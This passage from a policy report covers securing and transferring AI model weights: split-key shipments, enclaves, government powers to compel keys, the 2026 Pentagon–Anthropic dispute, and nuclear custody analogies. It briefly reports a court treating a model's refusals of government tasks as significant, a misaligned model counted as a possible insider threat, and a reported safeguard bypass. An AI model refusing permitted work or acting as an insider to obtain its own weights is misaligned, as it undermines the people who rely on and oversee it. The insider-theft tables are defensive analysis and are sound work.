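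The draft standard names two possible defences. One is for the accelerator's firmware to check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the main processor. The other is to fuse many small operations into larger programs that reviewers have checked as a whole, so the host doesn't control their order. Companies could fuse operations without help from chipmakers, but doing so makes their software harder to write. It suits a fixed job like answering questions far better than open-ended research on a model's internals.

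Closing most of the other gaps requires new chips. Security features take years to design into hardware, and companies can't influence a finished chip, so Thiergart and colleagues urge them to press manufacturers now. They leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for their SL5 target of 2028 or 2029. Until such chips are available, a builder who sends weights to an enclave has good protection against the recipient's ordinary administrators and remote hackers, but should assume that a skilled team left alone with the machine could get the key.

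## 2025 and 2026: carrying weights to a new custodian

The public trials of hardware-bound key release used small models that never left a commercial cloud. Meanwhile, OpenAI has delivered a frontier model to a government laboratory in locked briefcases, under armed guard.

### The briefcases at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 30 January that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) adds that the company would work with Microsoft on the deployment and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

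In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026).

Venado was not yet on the classified network, and its early users worked on many kinds of science. According to Vox, the laboratory moved it to the classified network in August, which cut off some of their projects. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August that the machine had changed networks and was running o3. The weights therefore seem to have spent about three months on a computer used for general research, although Vox reports that the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet.

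The briefcases appear in one sentence of an article published 11 months after the event, by a journalist who visited the laboratory in January 2026. Vox Media disclosed that it has a partnership agreement with OpenAI and said its reporting was independent. There is no particular reason to doubt the story, but it leaves out most of what a custodian would want to know. Even the number of OpenAI employees is uncertain, because the sentence is missing a word. Van der Weij added "an" before "OpenAI representative" when he quoted it in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. If OpenAI sent only one person, the guards were the only others watching the briefcases on its behalf, and guards can't necessarily tell the right drive from a wrong one.

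The statements from OpenAI, the laboratory and the NNSA (2025), the federal agency that oversees the laboratory, do not cover these points:

- whether OpenAI encrypted the weights
- who held the key, if there was one
- how many copies the laboratory made, including backups
- whether the laboratory must eventually return or delete the weights

How secure the journey was depends mostly on whether the weights were encrypted. If they weren't, the locks and guards were the main protection, and anyone who got a few minutes alone with an open case could have copied them. If OpenAI encrypted the weights and sent the key separately, the guards mainly prevented loss and delay. OpenAI presumably kept its own copy, since it was also selling access to o3.

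It is also unclear whether the laboratory has since received a newer model. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), published in July, refers only to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado. Most of the new help OpenAI promises researchers in it is access to models through the company's own services, which requires no transfer of weights.

### Classified clouds and customised models

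OpenAI chose a different arrangement for the Pentagon. Under the terms described in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and keeps security-cleared employees involved. OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. That threat is effective if OpenAI can then shut the model down, but it would be much less so against a customer with a readable copy of the weights in its own building. OpenAI did not say who owns the machines that hold the weights or whether their administrators could copy them.

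In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which carry classified work (Washington Technology, *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks*, 2026). These agreements are weak evidence of transfers, because a developer can supply a classified network while the developer or a cloud company keeps custody of the weights. The Intercept (2026) has since obtained a contract covering OpenAI's classified deployment and is waiting for the other companies' documents.

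Some governments want models they can change. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the American company Reflection agreed to give the Department of Energy models that the department can customise for its own data, using its own computers. Reflection is also working on a "sovereign AI cloud" with South Korea. If a developer has already published a model's weights, nobody needs to keep them secret while transferring them to a government. A version trained on secret government data would still need protection, and the government might want to keep that version from the developer too.

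### The draft SL5 rules for moving weights

The draft SL5 standard has some of the most specific published rules for moving weights. Thiergart and colleagues confine each Weight Enclave, the isolated system that holds the weights, to a single facility. A company may have enclaves at several facilities but may not connect them directly by network. Anything too large for an enclave's egress limit must leave on encrypted physical media "with appropriate physical safeguards", which leaves the company to choose the escorts and locks.

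The rule is a small burden for a single shipment, since a courier can deliver 2 TB within a day. It is a much larger burden for companies that train one model across several sites, because the machines at those sites normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that such sites might exchange updates by drive once a day. They acknowledge that the rule may make training across sites infeasible.

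Other traffic can still travel between a company's facilities over a network. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that the traffic stays encrypted if one device has a flaw or back door. The second device adds less protection if both suppliers used the same faulty component, and an administrator who manages the keys for both devices could defeat both. Thiergart and colleagues are themselves unsure whether several encryptors in series can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states. Even when encrypted, traffic from a Weight Enclave must run through hardened conduit or alarmed cable once it leaves the protected area.

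Custodians could apply this idea to drives by encrypting the weights twice, using software from different suppliers and separate keys. Anyone who held both keys could still open the drive, so a transfer between two organisations also needs a rule about who holds each key.

### A dual-key transfer, step by step

The following illustrative transfer of a 2 TB model from a company to an agency combines published methods: split keys, the escorts and encrypted drives in the draft SL5 standard, and the release of keys to an attested enclave. No company or agency has announced a transfer that uses all of them.

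1. The company and the agency each bring a hardware security module to the company's packing room. Each module generates a random 32-byte key share. The data key is the XOR of the two shares, so neither organisation chooses it.
2. A packing program that both sides have read and signed combines the shares, encrypts the weights onto drives and wipes the key. It records one hash of the readable weights and another of the ciphertext, and both sides sign the record.
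3. One employee from each organisation escorts the drives to the agency. Other mixed pairs bring the two modules, on different days.
4. Staff from both sides check the seals on the drives and compare the hash of the ciphertext with the record.
5. An enclave at the agency supplies attestation. Each organisation checks it independently, then has its module encrypt its share so that only that enclave can open it.
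6. The enclave combines the shares, decrypts the weights and reports their hash. If the hash matches the record, the enclave starts running the model.
7. The company keeps its own copy, or destroys it in front of witnesses from both sides.

| Step | What one person could still do | What two colluding people could do | If someone loses a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make the key | Learn one share, which reveals nothing about the key | Get the key, if each can extract a different side's share | Generate two new shares |
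| 2. Pack | Copy the readable weights or record the key, if the watcher misses it | Do the same without needing to hide it from each other | Pack again with a new key |
| 3. Carry | Steal or delay the drives, gaining only ciphertext | Copy the ciphertext and reseal the case | Pack and send again |
| 4. Check | Reject a good shipment | Accept a swapped drive, which step 6 should detect | Pack and send again |
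| 5. Release | Block the transfer, or send one share to the wrong machine | Send both shares to an ordinary computer, if they control one module each | Pack and send again |
| 6. Load | Copy the weights, if able to defeat the enclave or misuse the approved software | Leave an attacker alone with the server | The model runs until the enclave restarts, then stays locked until a new shipment arrives |
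| 7. Keep or destroy | Hide a copy made earlier | Destroy a dummy drive, unless another witness checks its contents | If the company has deleted its copy, the model is gone once the enclave stops |

The packing room is the weakest point before loading, because the weights there are still readable and one person could copy them all. Staff can make copying harder by numbering the drives, counting them in and out, and using a machine with no spare ports.

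The design is much stronger between packing and loading. Two couriers who conspire get 2 TB of ciphertext, the same as one courier acting alone. To read it, they would also need the shares, so they would have to corrupt someone with access to each module. If each module works only when two employees present their cards, a thief who cannot break into the modules needs a copy of the drives and help from four employees across two organisations.

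A classified destination weakens the company's veto. Normally the company could keep its module at its own offices and answer the enclave's request over the internet, but a classified facility is isolated from the internet. The module has to go to the agency's building, where the agency controls the doors and the guards. The American officers at the Thor bases were in a similar position, holding their own key on someone else's site. A module that wipes its share when someone opens it is harder to bypass than the Thor switch was, but the agency could still put pressure on the employee who operates it.

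The company could reduce this risk with Simmons's method for the missile battery, by keeping one more piece of the key at headquarters until the enclave has passed its checks. The piece would be 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal characters, short enough to read out over a secure telephone. Headquarters would then have to be reachable whenever the enclave restarted, unless the company let the agency store the piece and gave up this part of its veto.

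Losing a share causes a delay of only a few days as long as the company still has the weights. A stolen share needs a quicker response, because the thief may also have copied the drives and be looking for the other share. The organisation with that other share should destroy it at once. If no copy of it survives, every copy of the shipment becomes permanently unreadable, including the thief's.

Comparing hashes detects damage and substitution, but not theft, because copying a file doesn't change it. The ciphertext hash shows whether a drive has been swapped before anyone releases a share, and the hash of the readable weights confirms that the enclave has decrypted what the company packed. Both hashes will still match if the packers chose the wrong version of the model or tampered with it beforehand, so the agency should also ask for a hash that the training team recorded separately.

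### Where the protection ends

The split key protects the weights only between packing and decryption in the agency's enclave. After that, the two organisations depend on the enclave and its approved software.

The model is also exposed for much longer once it is loaded than during shipment. According to Vox, supercomputers at Los Alamos now last three to five years on average. If the drives spend three days in transit and the agency then runs the model for three years, the trip is about 0.3% of the total time. An agency that spends heavily on couriers but little on watching the server has its priorities wrong.

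The company can also lose its veto if the agency customises the model. Training the model on the agency's own data produces new weights, which contain most of what a thief would want from the original. If the enclave encrypts these with a key that only the agency controls, the company's veto doesn't cover them. If the data were secret, the company might not even have the right to inspect the new weights. The two organisations need to agree before the transfer whether the enclave may save new weights. If it may, opening them must require both shares for the company to keep its veto.

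A company that keeps a readable copy can still use or sell the model without the agency's approval, and it can still lose the model. The agency can therefore veto only the shipment. To make the veto mutual, the company would have to put its own copy under the same two-share control and delete every other copy.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

Someone who has a file can prove it fairly easily. A verifier picks a fresh random number and asks for the hash of that number joined to the file. Only someone with access to the file can calculate the answer, and the verifier can check it using their own copy. No similar test can prove that someone doesn't have the file, because a person who has it can always answer as if they didn't.

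Witnesses can confirm that a particular drive no longer holds the weights, but they can't rule out a copy on another drive. Before a drive is shredded, they can hash its contents to make sure it isn't a dummy, then watch the machine destroy it. If the drive will be reused, they can fill it with random data and read all of it back. If a 2 TB drive returns all 2 TB of that data and has no hidden capacity, it has no room left for the weights. Solid-state drives do have some spare capacity that users can't reach, so shredding is safer.

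The witnesses may also have little evidence to show afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras from the protected areas where weights are stored, so the record of weights being destroyed there might be a signed form. The ban is sensible for secrecy, but anyone who wasn't in the room has to trust the people who were.

Even an honest company may miss a copy. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 100 copies and an independent 1% chance of overlooking each one. The chance that at least one survives is then 63%. Its search also can't find a copy that an employee took home a year earlier.

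Encrypted copies are easier to deal with, because destroying either share of a 2-of-2 key makes every copy unreadable, wherever it is. The witnesses then have to account for a few 32-byte shares instead of every drive. They still can't prove that nobody recorded the share or the whole key, and the packing machine briefly held both.

An agency that received only ciphertext and decrypted it only inside enclaves could therefore offer better evidence of deletion than the company that trained the model. The agency could produce a record of every enclave that received the key and the software each one ran, then destroy its share of the key. The company's engineers would have handled readable weights throughout training, before any such record began. If a transfer requires the company to give up the model, the agency should plan for the possibility that a copy survives, and treat the company's certificate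 of deletion as a promise backed by any penalties in the contract.

Venado entered service at Los Alamos in 2024, so with the usual lifespan the laboratory would retire it between 2027 and 2029. Drives from a classified computer don't normally go back to a supplier, so OpenAI will probably have to accept the laboratory's word that it destroyed them. By then o3 will be several years old and much less worth stealing, which reduces the risk from a forgotten copy, but a newer model on the same machine would still be valuable.

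## 2026: officials who can order weights or keys handed over

In the illustrative transfer, the company can stop the agency from decrypting the weights by withholding its key share. But the agency is part of a government, which may be able to order the company to hand the share over. How much protection the share provides depends on whether the official demanding it has the legal authority to do so.

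### Improper demands and lawful orders

Suppose an agency director who wants a private copy of the model tells the company's employee to release the share. The employee can refuse or ask for a written order citing its legal basis. A director with no authority then has to forge an order, threaten someone or give up. If each of two holders would independently give in to pressure half the time, the director would get both shares a quarter of the time. Someone outside the director's agency would also have witnessed the attempt.

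A lawful order takes away the key holders' independence from each other, because lawyers for both holders read the same order and will probably give the same advice. Requiring five American holders instead of two would therefore add little. The hardest orders for a holder to handle are those that look valid when they arrive but that a court later overturns.

In 2026, the US government issued several disputed orders that restricted who could use AI models. None of them seized weights or demanded a key, but they are the best recent evidence of how a developer and the courts respond to pressure from officials.

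### The Pentagon and Anthropic's "veto power"

The Pentagon had been using a government version of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) describes what happened next. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the limits.

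On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He then made formal designations under two statutes, which Anthropic challenged in two courts. The district court in California ruled for Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

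| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Exclusion upheld, two judges to one (25 September) |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism and had no real basis for expecting sabotage | The Pentagon had good grounds to doubt that Claude would perform as needed |
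| Next step | Government expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) | Anthropic petitioned the court on 13 October to reconsider |

Anthropic held nothing like a second key, although Hegseth accused it of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The district court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The limits on use were purely contractual. Anthropic's remaining influence came from the weights, which it had trained to refuse some requests. The D.C. Circuit treated these refusals as significant, noting that they had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once.

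Under Secretary Emil Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable the model in the middle of a military operation. That fear had little basis for the model the Pentagon had, but it would be well founded for a model under the Weight Custody Manifest, because the builder can withhold a renewal. Michael also said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time for permission to make an exception, and he objected to this. The Pentagon would have to make a very similar call if a company kept the last piece of a key at its headquarters to read out over a secure telephone.

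The D.C. Circuit's ruling causes more difficulty for a company that wants a key share. The court held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. If the ruling stands, the government can probably drop a supplier that insists on holding a share. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who would never hold a veto. A company's veto is therefore most effective when the government badly needs its model, or when rival developers insist on the same terms.

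The ruling may not stand. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

### Two models withdrawn within hours

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company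 could not sort its users by nationality in time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government was worried about a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the flaw narrow and objected that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities, but the company complied. On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

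Anthropic kept its weights throughout, and its own staff carried out the order. It disagreed with the order and had respectable legal arguments against it, yet it obeyed within hours and negotiated instead of suing. (One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion, did sue.) A company's key holder would probably respond to an order in much the same way. A company might fight harder over a copy of its weights, though, because it can switch a product back on but can't take back a readable copy it has handed over.

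That difference makes timing important. The district court's final ruling on the February orders came six months later, which would have been too late if an agency had already decrypted the weights. A holder who wants a judge to decide first needs the court to suspend the order until then, and courts don't always do so. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

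### American powers over weights and keys

| Power | What it could do | Main dispute or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Compel a company to supply the government, perhaps with the weights themselves | Whether it covers something the company doesn't sell |
| Export controls | Keep weights and keys from foreigners | Whether using a model remotely counts as an export |
| Supply-chain statutes | Exclude a supplier | Whether refusing a contract term is a security risk |
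| Court orders | Obtain a key or a copy of a file | How much work a court can force a company to do |
| Presidential seizure | Take over a company's property | Needs authority from Congress |

The Defense Production Act is probably the government's most direct way to get a copy of a model's weights. President Biden used its Title VII, which covers information-gathering, to make developers report on their training, safety tests and weights. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, the Act's main power of compulsion, a step the legal publication Lawfare called an enormous escalation. The government might argue that weights are just another product needed for national defence. A company that sells only access to its models could reply that it has never offered the weights to anyone.

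The administration apparently dropped the threat, so no court ruled on it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress did not pass the Act to let officials "extort American companies". Congress had last extended the Act only through September 2026.

Export controls can block a transfer but can't force a company to make one. Commerce's June letter relied on a power over emerging technologies and on another meant to keep items from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests it may not already have that power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related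 to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies, but never one so broad.

The case for controlling weights is stronger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers them the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so export controls on weights could keep foreign engineers out of the packing room. The export regulations also restrict sending someone a decryption key if the sender knows it will give them controlled technology without a required licence.

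A court can demand a key. In 2013 the FBI obtained an order for an encryption key belonging to Lavabit, a small email company. Its owner first handed over the key as 11 pages of tiny print, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He also closed the service. The law is less clear on whether a court can make a company build something new. In 2016 Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and the FBI found another way in before the courts settled the question. A company whose key share is in a hardware security module might therefore have to operate the module but could contest an order to redesign it.

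A president who sent agents to take the weights without authority from Congress would be on weak legal ground. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without such authority. Constitutional protection for speech might offer developers another defence, although Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026).

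Officials may not need a formal order to get a company's cooperation. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI agreed. A separate framework for government review of new models is officially voluntary, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". A key holder who treats such a request as an order gives up the main advantage of a second share. The company can reduce that risk by requiring a written order, and by having its lawyers check the order and tell the other holder before the key holder releases the share. These rules won't help if the company's executives have already decided to cooperate.

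### Choosing the second holder

Moving the second key share outside the company changes who can pressure its holder. But this doesn't protect the weights if the company still has a copy it can read in the United States, because the government could order it to send another copy encrypted with the government's own key.

| Second holder | Who could coerce it | Deadlock | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
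| Congress | The executive by force; party leaders by pressure | The model stays locked until enough members agree | Members may be absent or under attack |
| Court | The executive by force; Congress by changing the law | A higher court can decide | A duty judge could answer within hours |
| Foreign ally | Its own government; the US, through trade or military aid | The model stays locked unless the US finds a way round | The ally may be unreachable or want a different outcome |
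| International body | The country where it keeps the share; its main funders | Members can vote | Spare holders in several countries help |

Congress has the best democratic claim to check a president, but the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overrule an executive decision through a vote of one chamber. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. A share that the Senate could withhold whenever it liked might fail for the same reason. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests a different role for legislators, comparing judging whether a government AI system has good "character" to confirming officials. Congress could pass a law under which a custodian releases the share only after the Senate votes to approve the system. The Senate would then have a say before the model starts running but not afterwards,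 much as it can't easily remove an official it has confirmed.

A court is better suited to individual requests, especially if a statute sets out what the judge must check. In an emergency, American surveillance law lets the attorney general authorise a wiretap immediately and apply to a special court within seven days. Copying that rule for weights would be dangerous if the emergency release produced a readable copy, because a judge who refused the application a week later could not undo the release. Keeping the weights in an enclave whose authorisation lapsed after seven days would be safer. However, judges have few means of resisting force, because the marshals who protect them and enforce their orders work for the Justice Department.

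Washington has less power to compel a foreign ally. An American court can fine a company in California but has no comparable power over a British official who holds a key share in London. The Thor agreement gave the host nation a similar veto, but over missiles on its own soil. An American government would find it much harder to accept a foreign veto over a model on its own machines. The ally's interests may also change faster than the custody agreement, as Washington found when Greece and Turkey clashed in 1974. US law may be another obstacle. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the US framework for reviewing new models is unpublished, and that it is unclear whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

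An international body can reduce the risk of relying on a single ally. One design, adapted from Simmons's treaty example, would require the American share and any two of four foreign shares. Suppose each foreign holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency and a 10% chance of giving in to improper American pressure. With a single ally, both risks are 10%. With two of four, the chance that too few holders are reachable falls to 0.4%, and the chance that at least two give in falls to 5%. These figures assume that the holders act independently, but four members of one alliance may not do so if Washington threatens to withdraw its troops from all of them.

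Because the American share is compulsory, the other holders could never use the model against American wishes, as members of the NATO missile force that Knorr proposed in 1963 could have done with its missiles. The body would have to keep each share in its holder's own country, since a host government could seize all of them from a shared headquarters. Even then, any three foreign holders could lock the United States out of a model that it may have paid for. The case for this rule is stronger for a project that several countries fund from the start than for an American company's existing model, because no member of the project would be giving up something it already controlled.

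### Destroying a share under pressure

A holder who expects a seizure could destroy their key share, leaving every encrypted copy unreadable. Whether this is lawful depends largely on timing. Destroying a share on a schedule that both custodians agreed in advance is unlikely to cause legal trouble. Destroying it after a valid order has arrived, or when the holder can see one coming, could amount to contempt of court or obstruction of justice. A court fined Lavabit's owner heavily merely for handing over his key in an inconvenient form.

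The holder of a key share has a stronger case for destroying it when the soldiers or officials demanding it have no authority, but may have only minutes to decide whether they do. American officers in Europe faced a similar choice over when to destroy nuclear weapons that an enemy might capture. A foreign holder would be safer from American prosecutors, although destroying the share might still break the agreement between the two governments.

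A holder's threat to destroy their key share may not be credible either. If the company has kept another copy, destroying the share would delay the official by only a few days. If there is no other copy, it would destroy a model that was very expensive to train, and many people would hesitate to do that. Destroying the share also would not immediately stop a model that is already running.

An automatic rule would be more convincing. A hardware module could wipe its share unless the holder confirmed every week that all was well, so an official who detained the holder would soon have no share to take. But a court could order the holder to keep confirming. Unless the custodians had arranged deputies, a long illness could also leave them both without the key, as carelessness did at the cryptographers' association.

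### Protection from a coup, or an illegitimate veto

People who want a shared veto worry that AI could make it easier to seize power. A leader planning a coup has always needed soldiers, police and clerks, many of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do most of that work, the leader would need far fewer people to cooperate. Requiring a second key holder means at least one person can still refuse before the model starts running. Elections are a weak safeguard, since the leader might use the model to prevent the next one.

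Critics reply that an elected government should not need anyone's permission to act lawfully. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer wants the people most accountable to the public to set the terms of war. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a foreign minister answers to different voters. An enemy could also exploit the veto by bribing or kidnapping one key holder, which might disable the model when the country most needed it.

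The objection is strongest when a company can block individual military operations. It is weaker when the second holder must approve only new readable copies and changes to the approved software, because commanders could then use the model they had received without the second holder's approval. This narrower veto would stop an official from secretly taking a copy and removing its safeguards, but it would do little against a president who misused the official copy through the approved software. Stopping that president would require a veto over ordinary use, which would also interfere with legitimate presidents.

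Congress could answer part of the complaint about legitimacy by writing the second share into law, because elected legislators, not a supplier, would then have imposed the limit. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process for restricting frontier models, and Anthropic has asked for a statutory process when the government blocks a deployment. A similar law on key shares could require the holder to release the share within a day or explain the refusal to a judge. The president could still challenge the law in court or ignore it. But an official who demanded the share outside that procedure would clearly be acting without authority, and the holder would have much less reason to hesitate before refusing.

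## How far the nuclear comparison holds for files

A law on key shares would help only while the weights were still encrypted. Nuclear custodians had no such time limit, because a warhead is in only one place at a time and nobody can copy it by reading it. Some of their practices depend on these properties, while others would work just as well for files.

### The published debate

Most published arguments about nuclear analogies concern treaties and inspections, and few address custody. By mid-2023, OpenAI's chief executive and the UN secretary-general had both proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, replied that the two technologies were too different. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI's spread is much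 harder to limit because tens of firms and countries develop it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI also has uses in almost every industry and needs no scarce ingredient, like plutonium, that governments could control.

These are good objections to a plan for stopping the spread of AI, but they matter much less for guarding a single model. Banks use two-person rules for their vaults, so such rules can protect things other than weapons. A company can also keep its own weights secret no matter how many competitors it has.

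Ownership is a more important difference. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that governments developed nuclear technology and controlled it tightly, whereas private companies lead AI research. The U.S. Air Force could order its own staff to work in pairs, but a company and a government agency have to negotiate their rules, and each may distrust the other.

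*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where it breaks down, because learning that a nuclear policy won't work for AI is itself a lesson. In one of the works, Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, since each side risks exposing its secrets. A company and an agency that want to inspect each other's enclave software would have the same problem.

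RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that history offers lessons but no blueprints. It adds that governments adopted the nonproliferation controls they could agree on, rather than the most foolproof ones. Permissive action links (PALs) followed a similar pattern, with slow and uneven adoption, and custody controls for model weights probably will too.

### Part warhead, part blueprint

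Weights are easy to copy, like the drawings for a warhead and unlike the warhead itself. Nuclear custodians have a poor record of protecting such drawings. Hatz cites work by Ord on how Soviet spies undermined the security of the Manhattan Project.

Stolen drawings have often not been enough to produce a nuclear weapon. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. A thief with a bomb's drawings still has to find the plutonium, whereas stolen weights are a finished product that, unlike a bomb, can be copied as easily as a drawing.

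*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds no obvious parallel to this in nuclear proliferation. The warhead precedent may therefore make custody of weights look easier than it is.

### Counting warheads and counting files

If a warhead disappears, the next inventory is one short. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that nuclear inspectors rely heavily on this. Governments declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check these declarations with measurements, surveillance and seals. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest of these systems.

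Earlier nuclear inspections concentrated on the facilities that governments had declared. They repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite being inspected. A register of weight files would also miss undeclared copies, which are much easier to make than a secret enrichment plant. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the register's totals still match. Enriching uranium also scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

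Counting still works for drives, hardware security modules and key cards. For the weights, the closest substitute is a log of every time someone reads the files or obtains the key, kept where the people it covers can't edit it. The log's usefulness depends on how well its reviewer can tell unauthorized copying from ordinary use, because loading a model also reads the whole file.

A watermark could do part of the job of a seal. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested marks hidden in a model's weights that help the owner trace a stolen copy. They found that the method required few resources and was reasonably robust. In a transfer, the source could put a different mark in the recipient's copy, so that the owner could tell from a leaked file which custodian had lost it. That might deter an insider who planned to publish or sell the weights.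 It would do little against a foreign government that kept the file to itself, because the owner could not examine it.

### Locks and tamper responses

A permissive action link (PAL) is built into the weapon, while encryption protects a file only until someone makes a readable copy, which has no lock. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because a PAL doesn't restrain anyone after they have entered the code. But an unlocked bomb is still a single bomb that custodians can lock again if they recover it, whereas a readable file can be duplicated, and securing one copy doesn't secure the others.

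Releasing the key only to a secure enclave makes the nuclear comparison closer, because every copy outside the enclave stays encrypted. But the mechanism that restricts access is then part of the recipient's hardware rather than the file.

Files have one advantage over warheads, which is that custodians can disable stolen encrypted copies from another continent. Erasing a key share makes every encrypted copy unusable at once, while wiping a server affects only the copies on it and a weapon's tamper response ruins only that weapon. Erasing a share is much more useful during shipment than after years of use, when someone is more likely to have kept a readable copy.

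### A warhead in storage and a model at work

Nuclear custodians can tolerate slow procedures because they seldom need to handle a warhead and hope never to use one. A model's owner wants the model to run all day for as many people as possible, so requiring two people to approve each answer would be unworkable.

Most of those people need only the model's answers, though, so the two-person rule only has to cover the few who can reach the weights. The difficult cases are researchers and outside auditors who need to examine the model's internals. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose borrowing the secure rooms that nuclear and intelligence organisations use. Auditors would hand in their phones, work freely inside, and leave without any storage devices. A cheaper option is a locked-down laptop with no way to connect a drive.

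Photographing a screen is a very slow way to steal weights. If each photograph captured 2,500 bytes, a thief would need 800 million to copy a 2 TB model. A 32-byte key would fit in one photograph, so the laptop should never display a key. Volkov and colleagues have not worked out how much these measures would slow auditors down, but they mention possibilities from 20% to a factor of ten. At the high end, researchers would put a lot of effort into getting exemptions.

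Programs as well as people use the weights, and some of those programs are AI agents with access to the company's own systems. The draft SL5 standard already counts a misaligned model as a possible insider. Nuclear custody rules never had to stop a weapon from obtaining its own keys.

### Two leaks that nobody could reverse

The US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads in 2007 and had them back under guard within two days. Developers who lost control of their model weights have not regained it.

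Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and planned to release it gradually to researchers and partners. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, a 70-billion-weight model made by the French company Mistral leaked. According to press reports that Volkov and colleagues cite, Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it. A copy appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where Mistral's chief executive suggested crediting the company.

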